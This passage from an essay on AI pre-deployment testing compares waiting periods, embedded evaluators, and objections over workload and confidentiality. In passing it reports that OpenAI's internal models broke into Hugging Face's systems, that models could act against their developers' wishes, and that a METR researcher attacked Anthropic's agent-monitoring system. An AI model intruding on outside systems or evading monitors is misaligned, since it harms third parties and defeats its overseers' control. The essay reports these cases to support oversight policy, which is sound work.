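The end of training is a less definite starting point than a filing. OpenAI kept fine-tuning GPT-4 for months after the date it gave for the end of training. If Anthropic counted from the end of the main training run, the 14 days could end before the final version existed.

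Anthropic's 14-day wait normally contains ten business days, half the EU's figure of 20, but the two figures measure different things. The wait is the time between two events, and the company could test for all of it, part of it or longer. It is much longer than the 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview, but it applies to only one kind of work, whereas nearly all staff had no access to the model during the review.

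Both waits end at internal use, because a model can do harm before it is released to the public. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that staff could misuse a model, the model could act against its developer's wishes, or somebody could steal its weights. A testing window that ends at public release doesn't show how much testing came before those risks began.

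Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would instead count the waiting period from public release. A company couldn't use a model to build its successor until the public had used that model for at least 90 days. Outsiders could check this start date more easily than any other, but most of the wait would consist of testing by customers, and its length wouldn't show how long anyone had tested the model before release.

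### Evaluators who stay

Embedded evaluators have much the same access to a company's systems, staff and documents as an employee. Some of their visits still have a clear length. In March 2026, one METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking the system that monitors its AI agents. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which OpenAI's internal models had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. They had planned to spend two days there.

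Charnock, Williams and colleagues think evaluators should be present at AI companies continuously, because models and safeguards change too quickly for occasional visits. They compare this to the US nuclear regulator stationing at least two resident inspectors at every plant. How long an inspector has worked at a plant is different from how long any one inspection took, and the same distinction would apply to an evaluator at an AI company.

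Suppose an evaluator moved into the offices of Heron's developer on 5 January 2026. By Heron's launch on 12 May, it would have had access to the company for 127 days. If the next model came out on 12 August, the same method would give that model a window of 219 days, even if the evaluator spent less time on it. Counting from the first test of each model to the last wouldn't work either, because the evaluator might test an early Heron checkpoint in February, work on something else for two months and return to Heron in May.

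To reconstruct how long a model was tested, an analyst would need a log with the date of each test, the checkpoint tested and the hours spent. Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter. If those reports didn't date each test, an analyst could only place a test within a period of about three months.

### Arguments against longer tests and fuller disclosure

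**Workload.** Few organisations can do this work, so long tests take up scarce staff time. A team that tested one model at a time, for 20 business days each, could test about twelve a year. Embedded work may also take people away from pre-release tests. Developers have to vet evaluators, supervise them and set up secure access, although standard contracts and a single contact person would reduce the burden. This workload is a good reason to reserve long tests for substantially new models, as AEF-1 does.

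A developer may have to postpone a launch while evaluators finish, but it can avoid some of this delay by letting them test checkpoints during training. Delaying only the public release may do little good, and the AI Futures Project's *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against doing so while development and internal use continue.

Even waits before internal use may achieve less than their supporters hope. In a model of AI progress that Gould and Bostock used, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays were limited because researchers could keep using the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse. These figures measure only how much waits slow AI progress, and a wait could still give testers time to find a dangerous fault.

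**Models that change.** Charnock and colleagues warn that a long test may cover a model too different from the released one. Freezing the model would prevent this, but the developer then couldn't fix faults as testers found them. It would be better to test an early checkpoint at length and then the final version briefly, which is roughly how METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The developer would have to publish separate dates for each version.

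Confidentiality is a serious objection to embedded evaluators, who may overhear conversations or see projects unrelated to their work. Courts can also force disclosure, as when a US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Companies can limit what evaluators see and take away, and can bar them from joining a competitor for a period afterwards.

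Confidentiality is a much weaker objection to publishing testing dates. Before launch, the dates could reveal a company's release plans, but afterwards they reveal little more than how quickly it turns a checkpoint into a product. Charnock, Williams and colleagues say one option for secretive companies is to publish an assessment's purpose and dates but none of its findings. METR published its timeline for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on the day the model came out.
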